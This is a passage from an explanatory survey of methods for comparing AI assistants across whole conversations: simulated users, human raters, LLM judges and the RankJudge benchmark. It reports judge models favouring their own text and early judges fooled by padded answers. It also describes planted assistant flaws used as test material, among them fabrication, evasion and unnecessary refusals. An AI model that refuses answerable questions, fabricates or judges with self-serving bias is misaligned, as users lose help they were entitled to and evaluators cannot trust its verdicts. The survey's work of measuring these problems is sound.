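An evaluator can reduce the role of luck by giving both assistants a user with the same facts, temperament and opening message. The simulator in TurnFlow also uses fixed rules to choose the user's next move. When Chen and colleagues changed the language model behind the simulator, no assistant's pass rate on 100 scenarios moved by more than 4%. Seshadri and colleagues' simulated users had no such rules, and the same assistant's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9% depending on which model played the user. The tasks were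 different, so the rules may not explain the whole difference. The top two models in TurnFlow are less than one point apart, so even the smaller shift could reverse their order.

Simulated users also sometimes stray from their instructions. In *EVA-Bench*, Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues (2026) test voice assistants with simulated callers and check every conversation before scoring it. They had to rerun 12.0% of conversations because of simulator errors, nearly all of this kind. Without the check, some of these errors would have counted as failures by the assistant. Evaluators should report the reruns for each assistant, because an assistant that often confuses the simulator may also confuse people.

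### How well simulators stand in for people

Dou and colleagues tested whether simulated users lead to the same ratings as real ones. They had GPT-4o play the user and rate the assistants, then compared its ratings with the real users' ratings. They grouped the conversations by assistant and by difficulty or type of document, which gave 27 average ratings for each task. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that simulated and real users put the 27 groups in the same order, and 0 would mean that the two orders were unrelated.

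| | Simulator with basic instructions | Simulator with a user profile |
|---|---|---|
| Maths tutoring | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| Document writing | 0.55 | 0.70 |

Each profile describes how a particular person writes and behaves. For documents, it also describes what the person knows and wants. A simulated conversation with a profile cost about ten cents.

These correlations are encouraging, but I would not read them as they stand.

 

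The profiles came from the same conversations that the simulator then had to reproduce, so a profile that records a student's confusion or complaints may contain hints about how well the assistant did. The document ratings also include one easy distinction, because people rated seven of the nine assistants about the same and only the two Phi-3 models differed clearly. If those two came last for every type of document, a simulator that put them last but otherwise ordered the assistants at random would score about 0.52 on average. The basic simulator scored 0.55, which is barely better. The simulator that scored 0.70 seems to have some ability to order the other seven, but not much.

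Simulated users also write differently from people. In maths tutoring, people averaged 15.5 words per message, compared with 89.5 for a simulator without a profile and 23.5 for one with a profile. *AutoSim* (2026) reports a similar gap for search, with 12.8 words for people and 37.5 for the simulator. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared seven simulators with 1,000 real conversations and found that simulated users generally gave more praise and revealed more about themselves. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, 49.0% of messages were polite when GPT-4o played the user, compared with 15.3% when people did. The assistant completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators.

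Telling a simulator to act more like a person doesn't reliably make it do so. In *AutoSim*, a program could still distinguish simulated sessions from real ones after every change to the instructions, including the addition of real examples. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap*, instructions based on the study's findings lowered a simulator's overall resemblance to people from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

Training a simulator on real users' messages has had mixed results. UserLM, which was trained this way, was the closest to people on most of Liu and colleagues' measures, but its training data overlapped with the source of their real conversations. On the customer-service tasks in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap*, it scored 62.0 for resemblance, against 76.0 for the best simulator, and sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent.

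A simulated user who is too easy to help distorts the comparison only if this helps one assistant more than the other. Simulators probably understate the advantage of an assistant that asks good questions, because a user who volunteers everything leaves it little to ask about. Fixed scripts understate that advantage even more, because a scripted user doesn't respond to the assistant's questions.

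The errors also vary with the task. Seshadri and colleagues found that on tasks where the assistant had failed all five simulated attempts, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with American users. On tasks where it had succeeded in three of five simulated attempts, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with them. Part of the first gap is luck, because an assistant can fail five times in a row at a task it sometimes completes, but luck explains the second gap less easily.

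### Bias and variance

The choice between fixed and reactive users is a trade between bias and variance. Bias is an error that remains however often the evaluator repeats the test, and variance is the scatter from one repetition to the next. For an estimate of D_live, the difference between the assistants when users can react,

expected squared error = bias² + variance.

Fixed messages remove the variance that comes from the user, but they introduce a bias of D_fixed − D_live. Real users assigned at random introduce little bias but a lot of variance. Simulated users introduce some of both, but their conversations are easy to repeat.

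Results can vary a lot when the same task is repeated. In *From Conversation to Query Execution* (2025), repeated conversations usually differed by one to three user turns. Bogavelli and colleagues ran every scenario five times and found that differences between repeated conversations accounted for 40% to 80% of the variance in scores from LLM judges, while inconsistency in the judge accounted for 5.5% to 37.5%. Running a new conversation is therefore usually more useful than asking the judge to score the old one again.

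Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, give a formula for the variance of one system's average score over n tasks with T attempts at each. For two assistants on the same scenarios, it becomes

variance = σ_d²/n + 2σ_w²/(nT).

Here σ_d is how much the true gap between A and B varies from scenario to scenario, and σ_w is how much one assistant's score varies between conversations on the same scenario. The 2 is there because both assistants' scores vary.

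Suppose σ_w is 1.5 points on a ten-point scale, roughly what the disagreements in SimulatorArena imply, and σ_d is 1 point. The standard errors are then:

| Conversations per assistant and scenario (T) | Gap in one scenario | Average gap over 100 scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.12 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.14 |
| 18 | 0.50 | 0.11 |

To detect a one-point gap in a single scenario, an evaluator needs about 18 conversations with each assistant. For the average over 100 scenarios, five conversations per scenario with each assistant remove most of the noise that repetition can remove, since the standard error can't fall below 0.10 without more scenarios. If new scenarios are easy to write, adding them improves precision more than repeating existing ones. With 500 conversations per assistant, 100 scenarios run five times each give a standard error of 0.14, while 500 scenarios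 run once each give 0.10.

The same arithmetic shows how large a script's bias can be before reactive users give a more accurate result. Suppose that fixing the user's messages reduces σ_w from 1.5 to 1. With 100 scenarios and one conversation each, the variance falls from 0.055 to 0.030. If the reactive users behave like real ones, the script gives the smaller expected error only when its bias is below √0.025, or about 0.16 points. With 1,000 scenarios, the limit falls to 0.05 points, so in a large test even a slight misfit between the script and the conversation can add more error than the script removes.

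Running more simulated conversations won't reveal a simulator's bias. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* recommends comparing assistants broadly with simulators, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes easy and hard cases. If A leads with the simulator but B leads with people by more than chance would explain, the evaluator should trust the results from people.

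## People as judges of whole conversations

Readers can compare two finished conversations without having taken part in either. In *ACUTE-EVAL*, the paper that established this method, Li and colleagues start with a set of each assistant's chats with various people. They show the reader one chat from each set, side by side. The assistants' messages are in colour and the people's are in grey, because the reader should judge only the assistants. The reader answers one question, such as which speaker is more engaging, and must choose one of the two. The instructions strongly encourage the reader to write a short reason.

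Each worker's first comparison is a control question that pairs a conversation between two people with one between a person and a weak chatbot. Li and colleagues discard all answers from workers who prefer the chatbot, and from those who never give a reason. A worker who clicks at random still has a 50% chance of passing the control question, and adding a second control question would reduce that to 25%.

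A binomial test then checks whether the winner's lead could be luck. If the assistants were equally good, each choice would be a coin flip, and in 100 flips one side or the other gets at least 61 only about 3.5% of the time. An assistant therefore needs at least 61 wins out of 100 for its lead to be significant at the usual 5% level. The test assumes independent answers, so each pair of conversations is shown only once, and each worker can judge only a few pairs.

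### Different people on the user's side

The two chats in a pair may have had different human partners, so the user's messages weren't held fixed. A lively partner can draw better replies out of a dull chatbot, and showing the partner's messages in grey doesn't remove that effect.

If partners are assigned at random, differences between them favour neither assistant, but they pull the win rate towards 50%. Suppose A is better than B by one point on average, and the gap between two conversations has a standard deviation of 1.5 points before partner differences are included. If scores are normally distributed, A wins about 75% of comparisons. If partners add a standard deviation of one point to each conversation's score, A wins only 69%, and an 80% chance of detecting A's lead requires about 54 comparisons instead of 30. Fixed user turns remove this noise, but they may not fit the assistant's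 replies.

In the ACUTE-Eval experiments, the chatbots' human partners came from different pools. Li and colleagues reused chats from a competition for three chatbots and from an earlier paper for three others, and collected new ones for a seventh. Some of the differences between chatbots may therefore be differences between groups of people, which more comparisons can't remove. Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020) warn in *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* that the choice of human partners can strongly affect a chatbot's results, as can the instructions and the length of the conversation.

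### Wording the question

To choose their questions, Li and colleagues tested 13 wordings on pairs of conversations with an obvious winner. In each pair, one conversation was between two people, and the other included a weak chatbot that repeated itself. They picked one pair by hand for each of two tasks, small talk and discussing a topic in depth, and collected about 20 answers per wording. Agreement is the share of people who gave the more popular answer.

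| Quality | Wording with the most agreement | Wording with the least agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?" (87.5%) | "Which speaker is more engaging to talk to?" (82.5%) |
| Interesting | If one speaker is interesting and one boring, who is more interesting? (86.7%) | "Which speaker is more boring to talk to?" (69.6%) |
| Human | "Which speaker sounds more human?" (76.9%) | If one speaker is a person and one a bot, which is the person? (71.4%) |
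| Knowledgeable | If one speaker is knowledgeable and one ignorant, who is more knowledgeable? (100%) | "Which speaker is more well-informed?" (85.0%) |

The 17-point range for "interesting" could easily be chance, because with 20 answers each it amounts to only three or four people. Twenty people flipping coins would average 59% agreement by this measure, so the lower figures are also closer to guessing than they look.

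High agreement on an easy pair shows that most readers understood the question and noticed the flaw. It doesn't show that they would agree about two good assistants, or that the question measures the right thing. For example, readers would agree almost perfectly about which assistant wrote more words. The question about a long conversation may have done well here partly because repetition is especially annoying in one. It is also about whom the reader would like to talk to, while a developer may want to know which assistant served this particular user better.

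In another check, Li and colleagues put the same chatbot on both sides and asked the best questions about engagingness, interest and humanness. The results were close to 50–50, so readers had no strong preference for the left or right side. But people choosing at random would also split about evenly, so this check can't show that readers' judgments are reliable.

### Letting the assistant talk to itself

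Collecting chats with people is slow, so Li and colleagues also tried self-chat, in which a chatbot plays both speakers and people only read the results. Self-chats gave clearer winners. Earlier work had scored each side of nine matchups separately for engagingness, including some matchups between a chatbot and a person. Those scores differed significantly in five of the nine matchups. Side-by-side comparisons found a significant difference in three matchups when they used chats with people, and in all nine when they used self-chats.

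Judging chatbots by their conversations with themselves can be misleading. A chatbot from Hugging Face won 55% of comparisons with a simple baseline when both had talked to people, but only 26% when each had talked to itself. Its self-chats quickly broke down. The other six chatbots ranked in the same order under both methods.

In a self-chat, no person steers the conversation. A person can change the subject when a chatbot starts repeating itself, but a copy of the chatbot may repeat itself too. A self-chat about Lisbon would have no traveller with a diet and a budget, so it would hardly test whether the assistant can follow a user's wishes. The result would also depend on how well the assistant plays the user. Self-chat can reveal that an assistant can't keep a conversation going, but it is a poor way to choose between two assistants that can.

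### What an outside reader misses

When the user's messages are fixed, often no participant can report how the conversation felt, so readers have to imagine what the user would have thought.

People aren't very good at judging whole conversations. Numaya, Moriya and colleagues (2025), in *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset*, collected 314 chats of about ten turns between crowd workers and either GPT-4o or Llama 3.1. The workers rated how much they liked each chat from 1 to 5. For 96 of the chats, three outsiders then gave ratings as if they had been the user. The correlation between the users' ratings and the outsiders' average was 0.14 for chats about an emotional experience and 0.35 for chats about a factual topic. In one case, the user rated the chat 1, while the outsiders' average was 3.67.

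The outsiders also disagreed with one another, which by itself lowers these correlations. Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was below 0.25 on every question. If α was 0.25 for preference, correcting for the noise in the outsiders' average would raise the correlations to about 0.20 for emotional chats and 0.50 for factual ones. If α was 0.10, they would rise to 0.28 and 0.70. Noise might explain much of the gap for factual chats, but probably not for emotional ones.

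Even participants aren't a perfect standard. In a pilot for *AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026), three people read seven emotional conversations and predicted which of two replies the participant had preferred at each turn. They were right 50.0%, 63.1% and 72.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. One of the three had been the participant in one of those conversations, and weeks later matched only 60% of their own earlier choices. This result comes from a single conversation, and the choices were between replies rather than between whole conversations, but it suggests that no outsider could predict a participant perfectly.

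Long transcripts are also tiring to read. If two conversations have 20 turns each and every reply is 300 words long, the replies alone come to 12,000 words, which take 50 minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Having three people read each of 100 such pairs would take 250 hours in total. Much of the published evidence comes from shorter material. In *F-Actor* (2026), 12 researchers each rated 60 spoken dialogues in 56 minutes on average, less than a minute per dialogue. In AttuneBench, participants had to annotate every turn of their own conversations, and only 38 of the 200 conversations went beyond six turns.

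In a long conversation, readers may also remember different parts. Numaya and colleagues describe a user who wrote formally about taxes while the chatbot answered with "Ah" and "huh". The user later became more casual. They gave the chatbot 2 out of 5 for matching their style, but the outsiders gave it 4, 4 and 5. The researchers suggest that the user remembered having to adapt, while the outsiders focused on the later turns, when the styles matched. Readers may give late turns extra weight because they have just read them.

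### How often readers agree

Readers agree only modestly even when they compare whole conversations directly. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Shoaeinaeini, Harrison and Siddique, 2026), simulated users with different personalities booked hotels and restaurants through assistants built on GPT-4o, Qwen3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. For each of 175 pairs of conversations, two people judged which assistant the user would find more satisfying, or whether the two were about the same.

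The two annotators gave the same answer for 47.4% of pairs. Cohen's κ corrects such a figure for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance alone would give about 35% agreement, so κ was only 0.189. When both annotators named a winner, they agreed 65.1% of the time (κ = 0.304). The question was hard because they had to guess the satisfaction of a user who didn't exist and ignore whether the booking succeeded. The user's messages also differed between the two conversations, so these figures may not apply when the user's messages are fixed.

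Annotators called a tie in 22% of the ratings. In *Mem-PAL* (2025), two students compared 80 pairs of dialogues and also called more ties than an LLM judge did. ACUTE-Eval requires annotators to pick a winner, so its results don't show when they had no preference.

In *PADMÉ* (Chang, Mao and Qi, 2026), the researchers instructed customer-service agents to be good, middling or bad at one thing, such as friendliness or clarity, so each pair of conversations had an intended winner. Three people judged each of 150 pairs on that quality alone, with no ties allowed. The majority chose the intended winner in 73.3% of pairs. Two small language models screened the pairs, and among the 104 that passed, the majority chose the intended winner in 84.6%.

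These figures imply that people chose the intended winner in about 22 of the 46 rejected pairs, no better than chance. The instructions probably made little visible difference in many of these pairs. Yet removing them raised people's average confidence by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 2. Either the instructions sometimes had the opposite of their intended effect, or people can feel sure about choices that are close to arbitrary.

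Using more readers helps, but how much depends on the question. Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026), in *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, collected 1,053 ratings of 200 conversations in which one person recommended films to another. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from the conversations themselves. If one reader's ratings have reliability r, the average of k readers has reliability

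R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

For satisfaction, one reader's rating had a reliability of 0.30, and the average of about five readers had a reliability of 0.69. For how human the recommender seemed, the figures were 0.12 and 0.41. To reach 0.80, an evaluator would need 10 readers for satisfaction and 30 for humanness. But every recommender in these conversations was a person, so they probably differed little in how human they seemed.

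Adding readers is more useful than asking more questions. Müller and colleagues' 18 questions covered accuracy, trust, usefulness and other qualities, but many of the answers were correlated. This is a halo effect, in which a general impression of the conversation influences the answers to specific questions.

### Mistakes and tastes

The 65% agreement in Shoaeinaeini and colleagues' study could arise in two ways. One conversation in every pair may be better, with each reader independently picking it 77.5% of the time. Two readers would then agree on 0.775² + 0.225² ≈ 65% of pairs. Or all readers may agree on 30% of pairs and split evenly on each of the rest, in which case two readers would agree on 30% + ½ × 70% = 65% of pairs.

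If readers disagree because they make mistakes, adding readers will help, and a majority of five would pick the better conversation in 92% of pairs. If they disagree because their tastes differ, adding readers will only measure the split more precisely. An evaluator can tell these apart by showing the same people the same pairs again a few weeks later. Readers who make random mistakes will contradict themselves about as often as they contradict each other, while readers with settled tastes will repeat their choices.

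*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) examined single replies to people in distress, looking for ones that endorsed the person's view of events, for example by agreeing that someone else was to blame. A majority vote of ordinary readers caught only 60% of the cases that two clinically trained raters had both identified. The readers had been asked whether the behaviour was there, so their misses were mistakes rather than differences in taste. Better procedures can reduce such mistakes. *INTERMT* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2025) had annotators rate each turn before the whole conversation and explain their scores in writing, and reports that the explanations made the ratings much more reliable.

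Other disagreements are systematic. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which ratings of conversations varied with the annotators' identity and culture, and agreement stayed low even with 100 ratings per item. For companionship or emotional support, a majority verdict can therefore depend on who the annotators are.

The Lisbon example contains both kinds of disagreement. A reader who prefers A's table because they overlooked the sardines has made a mistake, and will probably correct it once someone points out the sardines. But two careful readers can notice B's question about the Gulbenkian and still disagree about whether it was considerate or annoying. In the second case, the evaluator should report how the readers split, and choose readers who resemble the people who will use the assistant.

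## Language models as judges of whole conversations

LLM judges evaluate long transcripts far faster than people do, but their mistakes are often biased in the same direction across pairs, and judging more pairs doesn't average out such mistakes.

### MT-Bench

The usual way of showing two conversations to an LLM judge comes from MT-Bench, which Zheng and colleagues published in 2023. It has ten two-turn tests in each of eight categories, such as writing, maths and coding. In one test, the user asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii and then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. To compare two assistants on a test, the judge reads two questions and four replies.

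The researchers first split the two conversations into two prompts, one for each turn. In one test, the user asked for five ways to turn famous artworks into activities for children, and then for a concrete plan for "your second example". Assistant A's second example was a Dalí painting, and B's was the Mona Lisa. A correctly planned the Dalí activity, but GPT-4, the judge, took the second example from B's list and marked A wrong. Putting both complete conversations into one prompt, A's first and then B's, made this kind of mistake much rarer.

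It is less clear what the judge was deciding. Zheng and colleagues write that they ask it to focus on the second question, but of the prompts they print, the one for scoring a single conversation contains that instruction and the one for comparing two doesn't. In the Lisbon example, a judge that focuses on the last message compares two tables, while a judge that weighs everything also considers how each assistant handled the museum request. MT-Bench's second-turn results are therefore probably closer to verdicts on the last reply, read in context, than to verdicts on the whole conversation.

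To check GPT-4's choices, 58 people, mostly graduate students, voted on the same material. These are the agreement rates for the second turn:

| Who is compared | All verdicts | Without ties |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and one person | 66% | 85% |
| Two people | 67% | 82% |
| GPT-4 and the majority of people | 68% | 85% |
| One person and the majority of people | 83% | 91% |
| Chance | 33% | 50% |

The first two rows support the paper's best-known result, that GPT-4 agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other. But agreement between people is a low standard, because when two people disagree, either may be mistaken. With ties left out, a judge that always matched the majority would agree with an individual person 91% of the time, though this figure is a little high because each person's own vote counts towards the majority. Leaving out ties also removes about a third of the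 votes, including every pair on which GPT-4 gave a different verdict when the order changed. The six assistants were also very unequal. GPT-4 and people agreed almost every time on the most lopsided pairs of assistants, but only about 70% of the time on closely matched ones.

MT-Bench is now too easy to be of much use, since GPT-4 already scored 8.99 out of 10 on it in 2023. Its human votes are also no longer useful for telling good judges apart. Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Learning an Efficient Multi-Turn Dialogue Evaluator from Multiple Judges*, tested four newer LLM judges on these votes, and each agreed with people on between 90.6% and 91.9% of the untied comparisons.

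No single test has taken its place. Evaluators now compare assistants using longer scripts, as in Hy-MultiTurn, or simulated users, as in TurnFlow. They can check judges using conversations with planted mistakes, so that the right verdict is known in advance. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides a large set of these conversations.

### A sound procedure

An evaluator should tell the judge exactly what to decide. "Which assistant served this user better over the whole conversation?" is a better question than "Which conversation is better?", because a judge could answer the second by grading the user's messages. If the user's messages are fixed, the evaluator should also tell the judge that, and that some of them may not fit the replies they follow. Otherwise the judge may mark an assistant down for the confusion that follows when the user ignores its question.

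The judge should see both transcripts in full, one after the other, with numbered turns and neutral labels. Even neutral labels can bias the verdict. Claude-v1, an early judge, favoured whichever conversation was labelled "Assistant A". The labels should therefore stay in place when the conversations are swapped, so that the swap cancels both label bias and position bias.

The criteria need more thought for conversations than for single replies. Zheng and colleagues tell the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and to ignore length, although depth and detail are easier to show in a long reply. None of the six criteria specifically covers remembering what the user said, staying consistent or asking a question when the request is unclear. An evaluator who cares about these should name them and say which matter most. Otherwise, judges may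 disagree about whether an attractive table outweighs the sardines.

It also helps to give the judge any facts it needs to check the replies. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 judge answers to ten maths questions, each in both orders, and it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of the 20 judgements. That number fell to 6 when GPT-4 had to solve the problem first. It fell to 3 when GPT-4 solved the problem in a separate prompt, without seeing the assistants' answers, and was then given that solution as a reference. For the Lisbon conversations, the reference could be a note that every meal must be vegetarian and every total must add up.

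The judge should write its reasons before its verdict. A language model writes one word after another, so reasons that come after the verdict can't influence it. The reasons should also cite turns, as in "A's table has grilled sardines at turn 4, but the user said at turn 1 that they were vegetarian", because a reader can't check a reason like "B was more helpful". The judge should be allowed to call a tie.

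Finally, the evaluator runs the same prompt with the conversations swapped and calls a tie if the two verdicts differ. Judging each pair once, in random order, takes half as many calls to the judge. Suppose the judge picks whichever conversation comes first in 30% of pairs and prefers assistant A's in 70% of the rest. With random order, A's win rate is 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 50% = 64%. Judging both orders gives the same 64% if ties count as half a win, but it also shows which pairs got different verdicts when the order changed.

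A judge can choose the same conversation twice and still be wrong. One that always picks the longer conversation will choose the same one every time, and even a judge that picks at random will do so half the time. In Zheng and colleagues' test, showing GPT-4 three worked examples raised its consistency from 65.0% to 77.5%, but its agreement with people stayed about the same.

### Small preferences over many turns

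A slight preference for one assistant's style may hardly matter in a single reply. In a conversation, the judge meets that style at every turn. Suppose A and B are equally good, but at each turn the judge's impression of B is 0.2 points higher on average, with random variation of one standard deviation of 1 point. If the judge adds up its impressions, B's total advantage grows in proportion to T, while the random part grows only with √T. The chance that B wins is then

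P(B wins) = Φ(0.2√T),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is 58% after one turn, 66% after four and 81% after twenty. A real difference in quality becomes clearer with more turns for the same reason, so a longer conversation makes the judge's verdict firmer without making it more accurate.

Position bias doesn't build up in this way, because the evaluator sets the order once for the whole prompt. It appears mostly when the judge has no strong reason to choose. Zheng and colleagues measured it on first-turn answers only. When both answers came from the same model, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders for 86% of maths and coding questions but only 36% of humanities questions. When it compared GPT-3.5 with the much weaker LLaMA-13B, it was consistent 98.8% of the time.

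Long transcripts may make position bias worse, since the judge has to compare replies thousands of words apart. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2026) tested four judges on recorded conversations averaging 34 minutes. Two of the judges, both small models, picked the conversation shown first about 90% of the time. At that rate, a judge can choose the same winner in both orders for at most 20% of pairs, and the rest become ties.

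A judge's preference for longer replies can affect every turn. If one assistant's replies are each 40 words longer, it writes 800 extra words over 20 turns. Some early judges were easy to fool with padding. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained lists and added a reworded copy of each list. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases, while GPT-4 preferred it in two.

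The best recent evidence on transcripts comes from a medical study, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026). Eight models played the doctor in 200 four-turn consultations with a simulated patient. The same models then each ranked all eight conversations for a scenario, with names hidden and the order random, after seeing one turn, then two, three and all four. A doctor whose replies were twice as long ranked 1.66 places higher on average after one turn, and 2.83, 3.00 and 2.70 places higher after two, three and four turns.

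These figures allow for differences between the models, but they don't prove bias, because a longer consultation may also be more thorough. Whether length is a good sign depends on the task. In Züfle and colleagues' recordings of strangers getting to know each other, picking the longer transcript matched the participants' own ratings in 61.3% of ordinary pairs. In their phone calls to book or change a flight, people thought the agent in the *shorter* call had done the task better 65.0% of the time. A judge that always favors the longer conversation will therefore tend to agree with people about the first kind and disagree with them about the second. With fixed user turns, both conversations have the same number of turns, so evaluators can compare average reply length and check whether the same assistant still wins among pairs of similar length.

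### Judges that prefer their own text

Ansari and colleagues were mainly interested in self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour text that the same model wrote. A high rank isn't enough to show it, because the model's conversation may really be the best. They therefore compared how different judges ranked the same conversation:

self-preference = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model's own judge.

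A value of 1 means that the model's own judge ranked the conversation one place higher than the other judges did. The table shows four of the eight judges and the average for all eight.

| Judge | 1 turn | 2 turns | 3 turns | 4 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 1.20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.05 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
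| All eight | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

On average, self-preference didn't clearly change with conversation length (p = 0.17). If it built up as in the formula above, it would roughly double between one turn and four, to about 1.1, but the 95% interval at four turns is 0.53 to 0.69. Perhaps a judge responds to a familiar style in the first reply, and more of that style adds little. Four turns is short, though, and GPT-5.6 Sol's self-preference did rise.

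The effect is large enough to matter in a close contest. Moving up 0.61 places in a list of eight means beating 0.61 more of the seven rivals, which raises the average win rate against them by 8.7 percentage points. Part of this gap exists because the other judges also favour their own conversations and so rank this one lower.

Hiding the models' names does little to prevent self-preference. On single medical questions, it averaged 1.24 places with names hidden and 1.15 with names shown, so the judges must be reacting to the text itself. Self-preference is also not a reliable sign of whether a judge is good or bad. In the study by Ansari and colleagues, physicians had not finished rating the material, so the results show which judges favour themselves but not which come closest to a doctor's view.

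The safest choice is a judge from a different model family than either assistant. Judges also favoured answers from their own family on the single questions, by an average of 1.27 places, though this includes answers from the judge's own model. If no outside judge is available, the evaluator can use one judge from each assistant's family and see whether they agree.

The study also shows that rankings can change greatly as conversations continue. Qwen 3.5 122B's conversations ranked first of the eight after one turn but last after four.

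### RankJudge and its planted flaws

People disagree so often about which conversation is better that their votes are a weak standard for testing language models as judges. Tang, Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by deliberately making one conversation in each pair worse, so they know which one the judge should pick.

Each pair is based on a machine-learning paper, a biomedical study or a company's annual report. GPT-5.5 writes two conversations in which a user asks an assistant about the document. One conversation has no clear flaw, while the other has exactly one, chosen from seven types and confined to a single reply.

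| Flaw | What the assistant does | Pairs in the final set |
|---|---|---|
| Self-contradiction | Quietly changes a correct claim from an earlier turn | 88 |
| Evasion | Sounds informed but avoids the main point | 108 |
| Disorganisation | Buries the answer among other correct details | 30 |
| Fabrication | Invents an answer that the document doesn't contain | 104 |
| Forgotten instruction | Breaks a rule the user set early on | 79 |
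| Missed clarification | Guesses what an ambiguous question means | 103 |
| Unnecessary refusal | Declines a question that the document answers | 140 |

The flaws are meant to be easy to overlook. The bad reply matches the others in length and tone, and a contradiction may only change "the primary factor" to "one of several factors". The user also has one of seven styles, such as sceptical, misinformed or vague, to vary the conversations.

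The researchers wrote each pair as two separate conversations with the same kind of difficulty in both. In a fabrication pair, for example, both users ask something the document can't answer. One assistant admits this and the other makes something up. If only the bad conversation contained an unanswerable question, the judge could learn to rate any conversation with such a question as worse. Copying a good conversation and spoiling one reply would have been easier, but a judge could then find the only difference between the two and ignore everything else.

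GPT-5.5 also checked the pairs. It rejected plans that made no sense, conversations in which the flaw was missing or in the wrong place, and pairs with unsupported claims anywhere else. Of 1,200 pairs, 821 passed. Disorganisation was the hardest flaw to plant, and 130 of its 174 pairs failed the second check, mostly because the reply meant to be muddled was still clear. The researchers then removed 118 pairs on which every judge was right or every judge was wrong, because those pairs don't help rank the judges.

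In RankJudge, GPT-5.5 writes the two conversations separately, so their user messages match in topic and difficulty but are not identical, and the prompt warns the judge about this. When the user messages are the same, a judge can compare the replies one by one, which should make the task easier, but it may also have to deal with user messages that don't fit the assistant's replies. RankJudge's results are therefore only a rough guide to that case.

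### Getting the winner, turn and flaw right

A judge in RankJudge has to name the better conversation, the turn with the flaw and the type of flaw. It gets credit only if all three are correct:

credit = 1 if winner, turn and flaw type are all right, and 0 otherwise.

In a four-turn conversation, a judge guessing at random would succeed once in 56 tries, compared with once in two if it only had to name the winner. Lucky guesses rarely succeed under this stricter test, but a judge can fail it even when it picks the right conversation.

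The researchers tested 21 models available in May 2026. They rated judges and pairs on a single scale, similar to chess ratings, so that the gap between a judge's rating and a pair's gives the judge's chance of full credit on that pair. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with 1959, and the small open model GPT-OSS 20B came last with 762. The table below converts the ratings to probabilities for a typical pair with a missed clarification, the hardest flaw, and for one with an unnecessary refusal, which was among the easiest.

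| Judge | Place | Missed clarification | Unnecessary refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 92% | over 99% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 88% | over 99% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6 | 73% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 11 | 48% | 98% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 21 | 1% | 38% |

A model that writes well doesn't necessarily judge well. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked below the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma 4 31B, an open model that costs about a quarter of a cent per pair. The researchers rewrote the judging prompt four times to fix Opus 4.7's typical mistakes, but it still did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.6. They suspect it decides too quickly, since it wrote only 549 tokens (pieces of words) per pair, compared with 1,723 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Writing more isn't enough, though, because several middling judges used 7,000 to 10,000 tokens.

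Weak judges tended to overuse the label "evasion", and the worst used it 41.6 percentage points more often than it was correct. The ranking of the judges hardly changed when they had to name only the winner and the turn (rank correlation 0.97), so mislabeling doesn't explain the ranking.

GPT-5.5's second place is suspect because the model also wrote and checked the pairs. When Opus 4.7 wrote a new set, GPT-5.5 fell to seventh and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third, while the other 19 judges stayed in almost the same order. The paper calls this self-preference, but one model wrote both conversations in every pair, so a judge couldn't gain by favouring its own text. A better explanation may be that a model easily recognises a flaw that fits its own idea of that flaw. The new set had only 107 usable pairs, so the exact rankings are uncertain.

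RankJudge also tells the judge in its prompt that exactly one reply is bad, and defines all seven flaws. But when two real assistants answer the same user, they differ in every reply, and both may make several mistakes.

### The human audit

The researchers checked the planted answers by reading a random 120 of the 703 pairs that remained at that stage themselves, and found problems in 17. Some had more than one flaw, and in others the flaw fitted more than one type. They removed these 17 pairs. Because problems were most common among the hardest pairs, they then removed the 34 with the highest difficulty ratings, which left 652.

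Some faulty pairs almost certainly remain. If 17 in 120 is typical, the 583 pairs that nobody read contained about 83 more. Even if the 34 hardest pairs, which were removed, were all faulty, about 50 faulty pairs would still be in the final set, or roughly one in 13. They are unlikely to change the broad ranking, which was almost the same with the hardest pairs included, but they could affect the order of judges with similar ratings.

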